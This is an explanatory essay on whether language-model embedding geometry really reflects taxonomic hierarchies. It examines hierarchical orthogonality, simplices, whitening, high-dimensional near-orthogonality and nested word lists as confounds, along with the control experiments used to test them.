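# Frequency, co-occurrence and dimensionality confounds in claims of taxonomic geometry

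## What a claim of taxonomic geometry says, and what a control does

A taxonomy sorts things into kinds and those kinds into broader ones. For example, a bird is an animal, and an animal is an organism. Language models represent words and longer pieces of text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a high-dimensional space. Several research groups have reported that the distances, angles or lengths of these vectors mirror a taxonomy. A model with that property would have learned, from text alone, something close to the hierarchy of kinds in a dictionary.

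Causes other than a taxonomy might produce the same pattern. Words differ in how common they are and in which other words appear near them. Spaces with thousands of dimensions behave differently from three-dimensional space, and the procedure a researcher uses to find a pattern can create part of it. Such a cause is called a confound, and a control is a comparison meant to expose it.

### Hypernyms, WordNet and a seven-word tree

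In an "is a kind of" pair, the more general word is the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym, so *animal* is a hypernym of *bird*. Researchers usually take such pairs from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database that groups synonyms with a shared sense into synsets. *Car* and *automobile* belong to the same synset, while the bank of a river and the bank that lends money have separate ones. Hypernym links join the synsets into a hierarchy.

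WordNet is not quite a tree, because some synsets have more than one parent. It also contains steps that ordinary speech skips, such as *vertebrate* and *chordate* between *bird* and *animal*. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) make a clean tree by keeping the parents that put each word as deep as possible below the top. They then remove words that do not suit their tests, such as those missing from the model's vocabulary, and close the gaps. Their running example is a small taxonomy with *organism* at the top and *plant* and *animal* as its children. *Flower* and *tree* are under *plant*, and *bird* and *fish* are under *animal*.

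The distance between two words in such a tree is the number of edges on the path that joins them. The seven words make 21 pairs:

| Edges apart | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | organism–plant, organism–animal, plant–flower, plant–tree, animal–bird, animal–fish |
| 2 | organism with each of flower, tree, bird and fish; plant–animal; flower–tree; bird–fish |
| 3 | plant–bird, plant–fish, animal–flower, animal–tree |
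| 4 | flower–bird, flower–fish, tree–bird, tree–fish |

Hypernymy has a direction, which distance does not capture. *Organism* and *bird* are two edges apart, and so are *bird* and *fish*, but *organism* is a hypernym of *bird* and *fish* is not. A set of vectors could therefore reproduce every number in the table without showing which word in a pair is more general.

### Where the vectors come from

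The oldest kind of vector discussed here is the word embedding, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Word2vec, the best-known method, learns these vectors from which words appear near each other. The vectors usually have hundreds of coordinates, but with only two, *bird* might be (2, 1) and *fish* (1, 1).

A language model also has two other kinds of vectors. As it reads a text, it computes a hidden state for each token (a word or a piece of one) at each layer, and this hidden state depends on the context. It also stores a fixed unembedding vector for each token it could output next. To score a candidate, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the candidate's unembedding vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. If the hidden state after "The owl is a" were (1, 2), the vectors above would give *bird* a score of 4 and *fish* a score of 3. The model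 turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so *bird* would be e (about 2.7) times as likely as *fish*. Unembedding vectors exist only for single tokens, so a researcher who wants to study a name such as "Babe Ruth" has to use hidden states.

Many studies whiten the unembedding vectors before measuring angles. Whitening transforms a set of vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It replaces each vector γ with Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ − E[γ]), which subtracts the average vector and then multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Suppose a set of vectors centred on zero has variance 9 along the first coordinate, variance 1 along the second, and no correlation. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are about 37 degrees apart, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at a right angle. The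 model's output need not change, provided the hidden states undergo a compensating transformation. Whether two concepts are at a right angle therefore depends on how the angle is measured.

The last tool is the probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from another model's vectors. A probe might take the hidden state of each word in a sentence and output "noun" or "verb". *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that high accuracy may mean that the vectors encode the property, or only that the probe has learned the task.

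### Five kinds of claim

"The model's geometry reflects the taxonomy" can mean at least five things. An ideal layout of the seven words helps distinguish these meanings. In this layout, each of the six edges has its own coordinate, and a word has a 1 for every edge between itself and the top and a 0 everywhere else. *Organism* is all zeros, *animal* has a single 1, and *bird* has that same 1 plus another for the edge between *animal* and *bird*. The layout is only a standard for comparison, and no model is known to use it.

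Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the step from a parent concept's vector to its child's is at right angles to the parent's vector. This claim is called hierarchical orthogonality. Researchers estimate each concept vector from all the words that fall under the concept (*bird*, *fish* and so on for *animal*) and intend it to represent membership in that concept. The motive is that a push towards *animal* should make animals in general more likely without favouring birds over fish. In the ideal layout, the step from *animal* to *bird* changes only the coordinate for *bird*, so the right angle is exact. Researchers usually measure the cosine between the step and the parent vector, which should be near zero.

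Another claim is that a probe can recover tree distances. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, look for a matrix B such that the squared distance ‖(h_i − h_j)B‖² between two projected hidden states approximates the number of WordNet edges between the two nouns. They then use a rank correlation to check whether pairs that are far apart in WordNet are also far apart after the projection. They use squared distance, which equals the number of edges in the ideal layout. There, *flower* and *bird* differ by 1 in each of four coordinates, so their squared distance is 4, the number of edges between them, while their plain distance is 2. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, use plain distances and add a probe for depth, the number of steps below the top. Their main trees are artificial.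 The prompt describes a small binary tree with random labels, and the model must find a path through it. Success on this task concerns a hierarchy that the model has just read, rather than one it learned from text about birds and fish.

The distance between two word vectors doesn't show which word is more general, so some claims rely on vector length instead. They hold that general words have distinctively short vectors or distinctively long ones, depending on the method. Researchers who use hyperbolic space, a curved space in which room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, expect short ones, because a tree's branches multiply in the same way and its root fits best in the middle. *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018) applies this to ordinary text, arguing that general words occur in varied contexts and should therefore end up near the origin. Yang, Feng and colleagues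 (2024) extend the idea to the token vectors of language models in *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, with frequent tokens near the origin and rare ones farther out. *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality* (2017) instead gives general words longer vectors. Its score for "u is a kind of v" is the cosine of the two vectors times the length of v divided by the length of u. If *animal* were twice as long as *bird* and their cosine were 0.6, "a bird is an animal" would score 1.2 and "an animal is a bird" 0.3. Because both predictions are in use, researchers studying vector length should choose one before they see the results; otherwise they could take either outcome as evidence of a taxonomy.

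Delta-hyperbolicity is the standard measure of whether the distances among a set of vectors are also tree-like overall. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances, one within each pair. Delta is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. For *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish*, the tree distances give sums of 2 + 2 = 4, 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 8, so delta is zero, as it is for any four points of an exact tree. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give sums of 2, 2 and about 2.83, so delta is about 0.41. Dividing delta by the largest distance in the set allows comparison between models whose vectors differ in scale. The calculation doesn't use WordNet, so a low delta is evidence for some tree, but a separate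 test has to show that the tree is the one with *bird* under *animal*.

Finally, a linear map may lead from child to parent. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, approximate the parent's hidden state by Ws + b, where s is the child's hidden state and the matrix W and offset b are specific to each subject area and level of the hierarchy. The map that takes "Tokyo" to "Japan" should also take "Paris" to "France". The ideal layout has such a map for its bottom level, because setting the last edge's coordinate to zero turns both *bird* and *fish* into *animal*. A model may not rely on a relation that a linear map can recover, so Sakata and colleagues also test whether it does. They subtract the direction for "part of France" from the hidden state of "Paris", add the one for "part of Germany", and check whether the model's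 output now favors Germany.

None of the five claims can stand in for another. Adding the same vector to all seven words of the ideal layout leaves every distance unchanged, but it changes the lengths and generally destroys the right angles. If a hundred coordinates related to spelling are added instead, a probe can learn to ignore them, but delta is computed from all of them. A confound can therefore invalidate one claim without undermining another.

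### What a control keeps and what it destroys

A control, or null model, repeats the measurement with the taxonomy removed and a suspected confound kept. If the pattern survives, the taxonomy was not needed to produce it. If the pattern disappears, the confound is not enough to produce it alone, but anything else the control removed along with the taxonomy could still explain it.

Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task to complement an existing check, in which researchers compared a probe's accuracy with what the same probe reached on random representations. A control task gives each word a random label, such as number 17 out of 45 for *bird*, and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. Nothing in the language connects the word with its label, so a probe that predicts the label correctly must have memorised it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy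 on the control task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat control tasks and selectivity as part of probing method in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks.

Controls for geometry are more varied, and their names can mislead. "Shuffled" covers two operations. A researcher can assign the model's vectors to words at random, so that *bird* may receive the vector of *therefore*, or keep each word's vector and move the words within the tree, so that *bird* lands under *plant*. Shuffles of the second kind differ in how much structure they preserve. Sakata and colleagues exchange parent labels only within one subject area and one level, which preserves the difference between general and specific words. Nava and Wyart pair a child's concept vector with the wrong parent's, which breaks both the taxonomic link and set inclusion, the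 containment of one word list in another. The words under *bird* are all among the words under *animal*, but they are not among the words under *plant*. Set inclusion is therefore another possible confound.

| Control | What the researcher does | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Draws a new random vector for every word | Number of words and dimensions; word lists and their set inclusion; the estimation procedure | Everything learned from text, including the real vectors' lengths and correlations |
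| Shuffled unembeddings | Reassigns the model's vectors to words at random | The exact cloud of vectors, and so the whitening; word lists and their set inclusion | Every link between a word and its vector: meaning, frequency and co-occurrence together |
| Shuffled taxonomy | Leaves each word its vector and permutes places or parents in the tree | The trained vectors with their frequency and co-occurrence; the tree's shape; the levels, if the shuffle stays within them | Which word stands under which; also set inclusion, if only the parents move |
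| Untrained model | Runs the same network with its random starting weights | Architecture; the division of words into tokens; the probe and its capacity | Everything learned from text |
| Frequency-matched pairs | Compares each true pair with an unrelated pair that is equally common word for word | The trained vectors; the frequency gap between the two words | The "is a kind of" relation between them |
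| Co-occurrence embedding | Builds vectors from counts of which words appear near each other | Pairwise word statistics | Word order, wider context and whatever else a language model computes |

An untrained model retains more structure than random vectors, because "hunting dog" and "dog" still share a token and so resemble each other without any learning. Frequency matching addresses a more specific confound. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (2017) observes that general words tend to be more frequent and to occur in more varied contexts. If *animal* is more common than *bird*, a measure of frequency can be mistaken for a measure of generality. Frequency matching can also use true taxonomic pairs whose two words are equally common. This removes the frequency difference but keeps the taxonomic relation, so it tests whether any effect remains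 without that difference.

Unlike the other controls, the co-occurrence embedding removes the language model and may well leave the taxonomy in place. It is built from normalised co-occurrence, which is how much more often two words appear near each other than their separate frequencies predict. If *bird* and *fish* each appeared in one text window out of a hundred, chance alone would put them together in one out of ten thousand. If they actually appeared together in three out of ten thousand, the ratio would be 3, and its natural logarithm, about 1.1, would be the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). These counts contain no rule that a bird is an animal, but they may still follow the taxonomic tree if people tend to mention related kinds together. Nava and Wyart base their account of taxonomic geometry on that possibility. A pattern that the co-occurrence embedding reproduces could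 then be a real trace of the taxonomy in text without being evidence that the model has any special machinery for kinds.

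## High dimension and whitening: when right angles and simplices come free

Hierarchical orthogonality is a claim about right angles, but two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are already almost at a right angle. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that this fact, combined with whitening, is enough to produce the main results of Park and colleagues. These are the right angle between a parent concept and the step to its child, and the simplex (a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron) whose corners are sibling concepts such as *mammal*, *bird* and *fish*. The argument is much stronger against the simplices than against the parent-child right angle.

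### From word lists to concept vectors

Park and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 coordinates. They whitened these vectors and defined each concept by a list of words. The list for a WordNet synset contains every word in the synsets below it, so "dog" is on the lists for both *mammal* and *animal*. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. The noun results for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, were largely the same.

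Adding a vector ℓ to the hidden state changes the score of a token y by the dot product of ℓ with y's whitened vector. An exact *animal* vector must raise the score of every animal word by the same amount, b, so that it doesn't favour dogs over cats, and (given a suitable origin) leave the scores of all other words unchanged. Park and colleagues use b as the vector's length, so that concept vectors have a size as well as a direction and it makes sense to subtract one from another. They expect training to produce only approximate vectors, with changes in score that scatter around b and 0 by amounts that are small compared with b.

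They estimate the vectors with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates a group from everything else. They average the whitened vectors of the words on the concept's list, then multiply that average by the inverse of the vectors' covariance matrix, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary more among the words. The result, scaled to length 1, gives the concept vector's direction. The concept vector's length is the average projection of the listed words onto that direction.

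Suppose the words average (2, 2), with variance 4 in the first coordinate, variance 1 in the second and no correlation. The plain average points 45 degrees from the first axis. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance gives (0.5, 2), which points 76 degrees from that axis, closer to the coordinate in which the words vary less. The words' average projection onto this direction is about 2.4, so the concept vector is about (0.6, 2.4). Fifty words are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so Park and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the noisy estimate towards a simpler matrix. They also tried the plain average as a concept vector, and the words' projections varied more.

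Their theorem on hierarchical orthogonality assumes that exact vectors exist. The step from *animal* to *mammal* is the *mammal* vector minus the *animal* vector. Adding this step does not change the scores of non-animal words, but it changes the scores of all mammal words by one amount and those of all other animal words by another, which changes the odds between mammals and other animals. An exact *animal* vector must not change those odds, so in the whitened space it must be at a right angle to the step. Three related right angles in the theorem follow by similar reasoning. The theorem does not show whether Gemma has such vectors, so the evidence has to come from measuring the angles.

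### The critique: emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran the published code, with the same settings, on concepts that they thought should not show the pattern. They used a dictionary of emotion words, which ChatGPT generated under headings such as joy and sadness, and a "nonsense" set of five categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects. The plots for both looked much like the plots for animals. When they replaced Gemma's trained unembedding vectors with random ones, the right angles and simplices remained.

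The critics' explanation begins with a toy vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose vectors in six dimensions are assumed to be perpendicular and of length 1 after whitening. (Whitening also subtracts the average, so the cosines would really be −0.2 and not 0, but this does not affect the result.) An invented parent concept contains the tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, and its child contains only *a*. The critics use the sum *a* + *b* + *c* as the parent vector, which is a mistake, because the dot product of that sum with the step to the child is 1 − 3 = −2, so there is no right angle. Using the average of the three vectors, which is closer to what Park and colleagues compute, fixes the example. The average has a dot product of 1/3 with both *a* and itself, so the step from parent to child is exactly perpendicular to the parent. An invented hierarchy therefore satisfies the theorem as well as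 a real one does.

But the right angle in the repaired example depends on the child's word being on the parent's list, as well as on perpendicular tokens. If the child's list is instead *d*, which is not on the parent's list, the same calculation gives an angle of 120 degrees.

Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The critics argue that token vectors in real models will still be nearly perpendicular, and that the theorem will then hold approximately for any categories.

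### How close to a right angle chance comes

Let u and v be random directions in n dimensions. Only their position relative to each other matters, so we can point u along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of v. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero. The squares of v's n coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square is 1/n on average. The cosine therefore has variance 1/n and standard deviation 1/√n.

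*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the same formula for a space of 384 dimensions, where the standard deviation is about 0.051. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions it is 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) plots the cosines of random pairs in 3 and 500 dimensions. In 3 dimensions every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, while in 500 the values cluster around zero.

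The formula also helps identify angles near 90 degrees that are not due to chance. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compares the vector for an emotion with the direction that most strongly makes a model write that emotion's name. The average cosines are 0.06 and 0.09 in two models, or angles of about 87 and 85 degrees. Unrelated directions in those models typically have cosines of 0.017 and 0.014, so the small alignment is several times what chance would give.

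All of this applies to unrelated vectors. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* also covers a case where the vectors are related. Three vectors of similar length that sum to roughly zero are about 120 degrees apart in any number of dimensions, because each has to cancel the other two. The angle to expect by chance depends on how the researcher constructed the vectors. This matters for the step from parent to child, which contains the parent vector by construction.

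### What whitening does to a vocabulary

The critics say whitening makes "almost everything almost orthogonal". *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) gives an exact version of this claim, listing identities that hold for any data set whitened with its own mean and covariance. The average vector is zero, the covariance matrix is the identity, and the average squared length equals the number of dimensions, d.

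These identities imply that the typical cosine between two tokens in a whitened vocabulary is about 1/√d, the value for random vectors, regardless of what the model has learned. The squared dot product of two vectors, averaged over all pairs, equals the sum of the diagonal of the squared covariance matrix. Whitening makes the covariance matrix the identity, so this sum is d. Dividing by the square of the average squared length, d², gives a typical squared cosine of 1/d. Before whitening, the typical cosine can be much larger. If nearly all the variance were in ten equally strong directions, it would be about 0.32.

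The critics are therefore right about the vocabulary as a whole, but an average over some 65 billion pairs is a poor guide to a small group of words. A hundred animal words could have cosines of 0.5 with one another and contribute less than one ten-thousandth of the average squared cosine. *Mammal* and *bird* can still have similar vectors after whitening, and Park and colleagues find that concepts close together in WordNet do. Their theory predicts this, since *mammal* and *bird* should both contain the *animal* vector as a component. The similarity between siblings shows that whitening did not make every pair of concepts perpendicular.

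Whitening can amplify noise because it gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. Ahnouch and Elaachak studied encoders for images and captions, not the unembedding vectors of language models, and the "hierarchy" in their title is the ranking of directions by variance, not a taxonomy. In one encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, the 95 highest-variance directions out of 768 carried 66% of the average squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards. If Gemma's vectors behave similarly, the angles in its whitened space depend mostly on directions in which the original vectors barely varied. Those directions could hold fine distinctions of meaning or noise.

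There is some evidence that whitening brings out meaning in language models. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to an unembedding matrix. These are networks that break vectors down into a small number of features, which are meant to be interpretable. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. Park and colleagues likewise found no hierarchical orthogonality when they centred the vectors but did not whiten them. But their result also shows that Gemma's whitened vectors have the right angles and its raw ones do not, so anyone who doubts that whitening gives the proper measure of angle has reason to doubt the right angles as well.

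The critics' test with untrained vectors can't settle what role whitening plays. Random vectors with independent coordinates already have nearly equal variance in every direction, so whitening hardly changes them and did not produce the right angles in that test.

Random vectors also differ from whitened real ones in how much their lengths vary. Ahnouch and Elaachak compared whitened embeddings with Gaussian "clones", random vectors with the same mean and covariance. In the six encoders they tested, the lengths of the real vectors varied roughly six to seven and a half times as much as those of the clones. They conclude that a claim about the distribution of learned vectors needs a null model with the same covariance. For angles between a parent and a step, matching the covariance may not be enough, because those angles also depend on length. Shuffling the model's own vectors among the words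 preserves both the covariance and the lengths.

### Why the parent-child right angle does not come free

The near-orthogonality argument is about the angle between a parent vector p and a child vector c, whereas hierarchical orthogonality is about the angle between p and c − p, which itself contains p. If p and c are unrelated, perpendicular and of length 1, the dot product of p with c − p is 0 − 1 = −1 and c − p has length √2. The cosine is therefore −1/√2, or about −0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 135 degrees. As the number of dimensions grows, the angle for unrelated vectors of equal length gets closer to 135 degrees rather than moving toward 90.

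The right angle holds only if the dot product of p and c equals the squared length of p, which means that the cosine between parent and child equals the parent's length divided by the child's. If the child vector is twice as long as the parent, the two must be 60 degrees apart. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore requires parent and child vectors to be similar by a specific amount. A process that pushed all concept vectors towards right angles with one another would remove this orthogonality.

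Not all the other parts of the theorem have this protection. The table gives the cosine each part would have if the concept vectors were unrelated and equal in length.

| Right angle that the theorem predicts | Example | Cosine for unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, and the step to its child | *animal*; *mammal* − *animal* | −0.71 |
| Parent, and the difference between two of its children | *animal*; *bird* − *mammal* | 0 |
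| Difference between two parents, and the difference between two children of one of them | *animal* − *plant*; *bird* − *mammal* | 0 |
| One step down the tree, and the next step down | *mammal* − *animal*; *dog* − *mammal* | −0.5 |

The critique is correct about the two zeros. In 2,048 dimensions, the difference between *bird* and *mammal* will be nearly perpendicular to almost any vector chosen without regard to it, so a plot showing it at a right angle to *animal* is not evidence of a taxonomy. Park and colleagues use such plots as illustrations, but their tests across all of WordNet measure the parent-child step and the pair of successive steps, where chance does not give zero.

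They also ran the control the critique calls for. They replaced each concept's true parent with a random one and measured the cosine again. The cosines were far from zero for random parents and close to zero for true parents. Using random parents and grandparents had the same effect on the test of successive steps. Park, replying to the critics, agreed that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines and said a revised version of the paper now included them.

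The expected cosine for a random parent depends on the relative lengths of the child and parent vectors. If the child vector is r times as long as the unrelated parent vector, the cosine is −1/√(1 + r²), which is −0.45 for r = 2 and −0.32 for r = 3. The lengths depend on the word lists, because an average over many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average over few. With 50 words for the child and 5,000 for the random parent, r would be about 10 and the cosine only −0.10. The control is therefore less informative for very broad parents than for narrow ones, and reporting the ratio of lengths beside each cosine would make it more useful.

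Gangloff provides an independent test on mathematical structures such as groups and rings. One structure counts as the parent of another if every instance of the child is also an instance of the parent. Gangloff used a collection of generated texts for each concept instead of a word list, and took the concept's vector from the model's hidden states. Hierarchical orthogonality did not hold for these concepts, despite the high dimension and even with the estimator of Park and colleagues. The vectors come from a different part of the model and each concept had its own separate texts, so this is not a failed replication of the Gemma finding. But it makes it hard to argue that any set of concepts in a high-dimensional space will pass the test.

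The emotion words are a less clear case than the critics supposed. Sadness is a kind of emotion, so a taxonomy predicts a right angle between *emotion* and the step from it to *sadness*. Joy and sadness are siblings, and the theorem does not predict a right angle between either of them and their difference. The critics presented a plot as showing one. Park replied that the plot still used the plane of *sadness* and all emotions together, and that nobody had estimated a vector for *joy*. Using the critics' word lists, Park obtained a cosine of 0.22 between *joy* and *sadness*, and 0.68 between *sadness* and *sadness* − *joy*, which is an angle of 47 degrees, not 90. The 0.22 is about ten standard deviations above chance, which is reasonable for two concepts that share a parent.

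The critics had expected *joy* and *sadness* to point in opposite directions because the words have opposite meanings. According to the critics, Park and colleagues replied that some contexts make both words more likely, so the two can vary separately and need not be negatively related. The critics acknowledged that the new controls were much better but still worried about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting concept vectors. If the two vectors are not opposed, subtracting *sadness* will not make a text joyful. This practical concern is fair, but it has little bearing on whether the geometry contains a tree.

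High dimension and whitening therefore do not account for the right angle between a parent and the step to its child, but nested word lists might. A random parent differs from the true one in meaning, but its word list also generally does not contain the child's words. The invented hierarchies that gave right angles, in the six-token example and with the untrained vectors, all had nested lists. Park and colleagues address this separately, with shuffled unembeddings and with word lists sampled at 70%. Even a right angle that depends on meaning might have a simple origin, since Nava and Wyart trace hierarchical geometry to word co-occurrence.

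### Why almost any categories form a simplex

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with no negative weights. For two points it is the segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. Park and colleagues represent a category such as {*mammal*, *bird*, *fish*} by the convex hull of its members' concept vectors, which is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. They prove that if the model can divide probability among the members in any proportions, the polytope is a simplex. With three members, this means the vectors do not lie on one line. If they did, moving along that line could not make *fish* more likely without also changing the odds between *mammal* and *bird*.

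The claim could be false of a model, but random vectors almost always satisfy it. Three random points almost never lie on one line, and four almost never lie in one plane. In general, up to n + 1 random points in n dimensions almost always form a simplex. Park and colleagues have 957 concept vectors, so if these were random, they would all form a single simplex in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. The nonsense categories form simplices for the same reason.

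The critics add that a random point almost never falls inside the hull of other random points, so it is unsurprising that one category's polytope does not contain the vectors of unrelated concepts. A hull with few corners spans few dimensions. With four corners it spans only three, so a random point in a 2,048-dimensional space has virtually no chance of landing in it.

Using more corners than dimensions would not help much. If a point z is a weighted average of the corners, its squared length is the same weighted average of its dot products with them. At least one of those dot products must therefore be at least as large as z's squared length. If the vectors have similar lengths, the cosine between z and that corner is close to 1, which in 2,048 dimensions is 45 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi that implies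 more than 2^1000 random points would be needed.

The three-dimensional plots of simplices look more impressive than this because each category's words gather around their own corner. For these plots, Park and colleagues used lists of animal words they generated with ChatGPT-4 and checked by hand, instead of WordNet's less familiar subdivisions of *animal*. They estimated the corners from the same words they plotted. The estimator sets a concept vector's length so that the listed words project, on average, exactly onto its tip, even if the list is nonsensical. Unrelated words project to around zero, and if the concept vector is the plain average of N random vectors in n dimensions, their scatter is about √(N/n). For a hundred words in 2,048 dimensions, the scatter is 0.22 on a scale where the corner is at 1, so a nonsense category will also show up as a tidy cluster at its own corner.

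Words left out of the estimation are a better test. Park and colleagues estimated each WordNet concept vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The held-out words landed near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings, the held-out words also landed near 0, because the words in a shuffled category have nothing in common that would place a held-out word near the rest.

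Real categories may also differ from invented ones in how far their corners lie from the centre. A reader of the critique drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is a single informal check, though simple arithmetic supports it. A whitened token vector in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 45 long, and the average of a hundred unrelated ones is about 4.5 long. If the hundred words had an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, their average would be about 15 long, more than three times the length for unrelated words.

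Park replied to the critics that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. Park also said that the theory predicts tokens concentrated at the corners, with some spread in practice. This prediction is more defensible than the simplex itself, which the critics rightly dismiss as evidence. But tokens gathering at corners would show only that Gemma's vectors group words into categories. A flat list of categories, with no *animal* above *mammal* and *bird*, would produce the same pattern.

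## Nested word lists: orthogonality produced by the estimation procedure

Every word on the list for *mammal* is also on the list for *animal*. Park and colleagues estimate both concept vectors from these lists, so some of the same words go into both vectors. That overlap is enough to make the difference between the child and parent vectors orthogonal to the parent vector, whatever the words mean.

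### Why a list inside a list gives a right angle

Suppose all token vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and a concept vector is the plain average of its words' vectors. If the parent's list has N words, the parent vector has a dot product of 1/N with each of them. It therefore has a dot product of 1/N with the average of any selection of them, including the child's list and the full list. So the parent has the same dot product with the child as with itself, and its dot product with the difference between the two vectors is zero. Under these assumptions, the result holds whenever the parent's list contains all the child's words.

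The six-token example of Golechha and colleagues is a case of this. Tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", *a* is also a "lant", and *b* is also a "nant". With averages, *blegg* is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and *lant* is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so *lant* minus *blegg* is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to *blegg*. With the plain sums that Golechha and colleagues printed, this difference is no longer perpendicular to *blegg*, but the difference between *lant* and *nant* is perpendicular to *blegg* either way.

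Gemma's token vectors are not all perpendicular, but the argument hardly requires them to be. If the child's list is a random selection from the parent's, the child's average is expected to equal the parent's, so the expected dot product with the step is zero for any vectors. If the children divide the parent's whole list without overlap, the parent's average is the average of the children's vectors, weighted by their numbers of words. The parent's dot products with the steps to its children, weighted the same way, must therefore sum to exactly zero. If the product for *bird* is slightly positive, the one for *fish* or *mammal* must be negative. Complete lists and plain averages thus guarantee a mean near zero, and only the scatter around it could carry information about the model.

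Park and colleagues do not use plain averages, but they note that their estimator gives similar vectors, and they derive the right angle for averages of random vectors. Their definition of hierarchy also covers the invented cases, since it counts one concept as subordinate to another whenever the second's word list contains the first's. They acknowledge this and say they are interested in natural semantic hierarchy. To show that meaning matters, they need a test that nested lists alone would not pass.

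### Shuffling the vectors and thinning the lists

Their control randomly reassigns Gemma's unembedding vectors to the words but keeps the word lists unchanged. In a reply to the critics, Park explained that this amounts to inventing concepts with the same nesting. A child concept's list might become *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, and its parent's list would add *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. With complete lists, the cosine between the parent and the step stayed close to zero after the shuffle, so the near-zero cosines of the real vectors on complete lists are not evidence of semantic structure.

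The critics were right, then, that made-up hierarchies pass the original test, but the reason is nesting, not near-orthogonality.

Park and colleagues next estimated each concept vector from 70% of its words, sampled separately for each concept, so a word could contribute to *mammal* without contributing to *animal*. The cosine stayed near zero with the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors, roughly nine times in magnitude the typical cosine of unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions. The test on two successive steps down the tree, such as *animal* to *mammal* and *mammal* to *dog*, showed the same difference between real and shuffled vectors.

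Nava and Wyart repeated the 70% test on Gemma and also found cosines near zero for true parents. When they shuffled the parents or the vectors, the cosines moved clearly away from zero. They found the same pattern, with more scatter, in vectors they built from a simple model of word co-occurrence, so the result does not require a language model.

Park and colleagues do not derive the value of −0.2, but the idealised case with perpendicular vectors and plain averages comes close to it. In units of the parent vector's length, every word that went into the parent's average has a projection of 1 onto the parent vector, and every other word has a projection of 0. About 70% of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's sample, so the child vector has a projection of 0.7, and the step from parent to child has a projection of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. If the parent's list is three times as long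 as the child's, the child's squared length is 3 in these units, and the squared length of the step is 3 − 2 × 0.7 + 1 = 2.6. The cosine between the step and the parent vector is then −0.3/√2.6, or about −0.19.

For a parent list k times as long as the child's, the same calculation gives −0.3/√(k − 0.4). The table compares this with −1/√(1 + k), the value for samples with no words in common.

| Parent's list ÷ child's list | Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | Shuffled vectors, no words in common |
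|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −0.19 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 100 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The 70% test is a fairly mild control, because most of the child's sampled words are still in the parent's sample. For a parent with a hundred times as many words as the child, even shuffled vectors would give a cosine that is hard to tell from zero. A stricter test would split the vocabulary in half and estimate parents from one half and children from the other. Shuffled vectors should then give the values in the last column, while the cosine for the real vectors should stay near zero if the orthogonality depends on meaning. Reporting the results separately for narrow and broad parents would also help.

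### What the surviving right angle depends on

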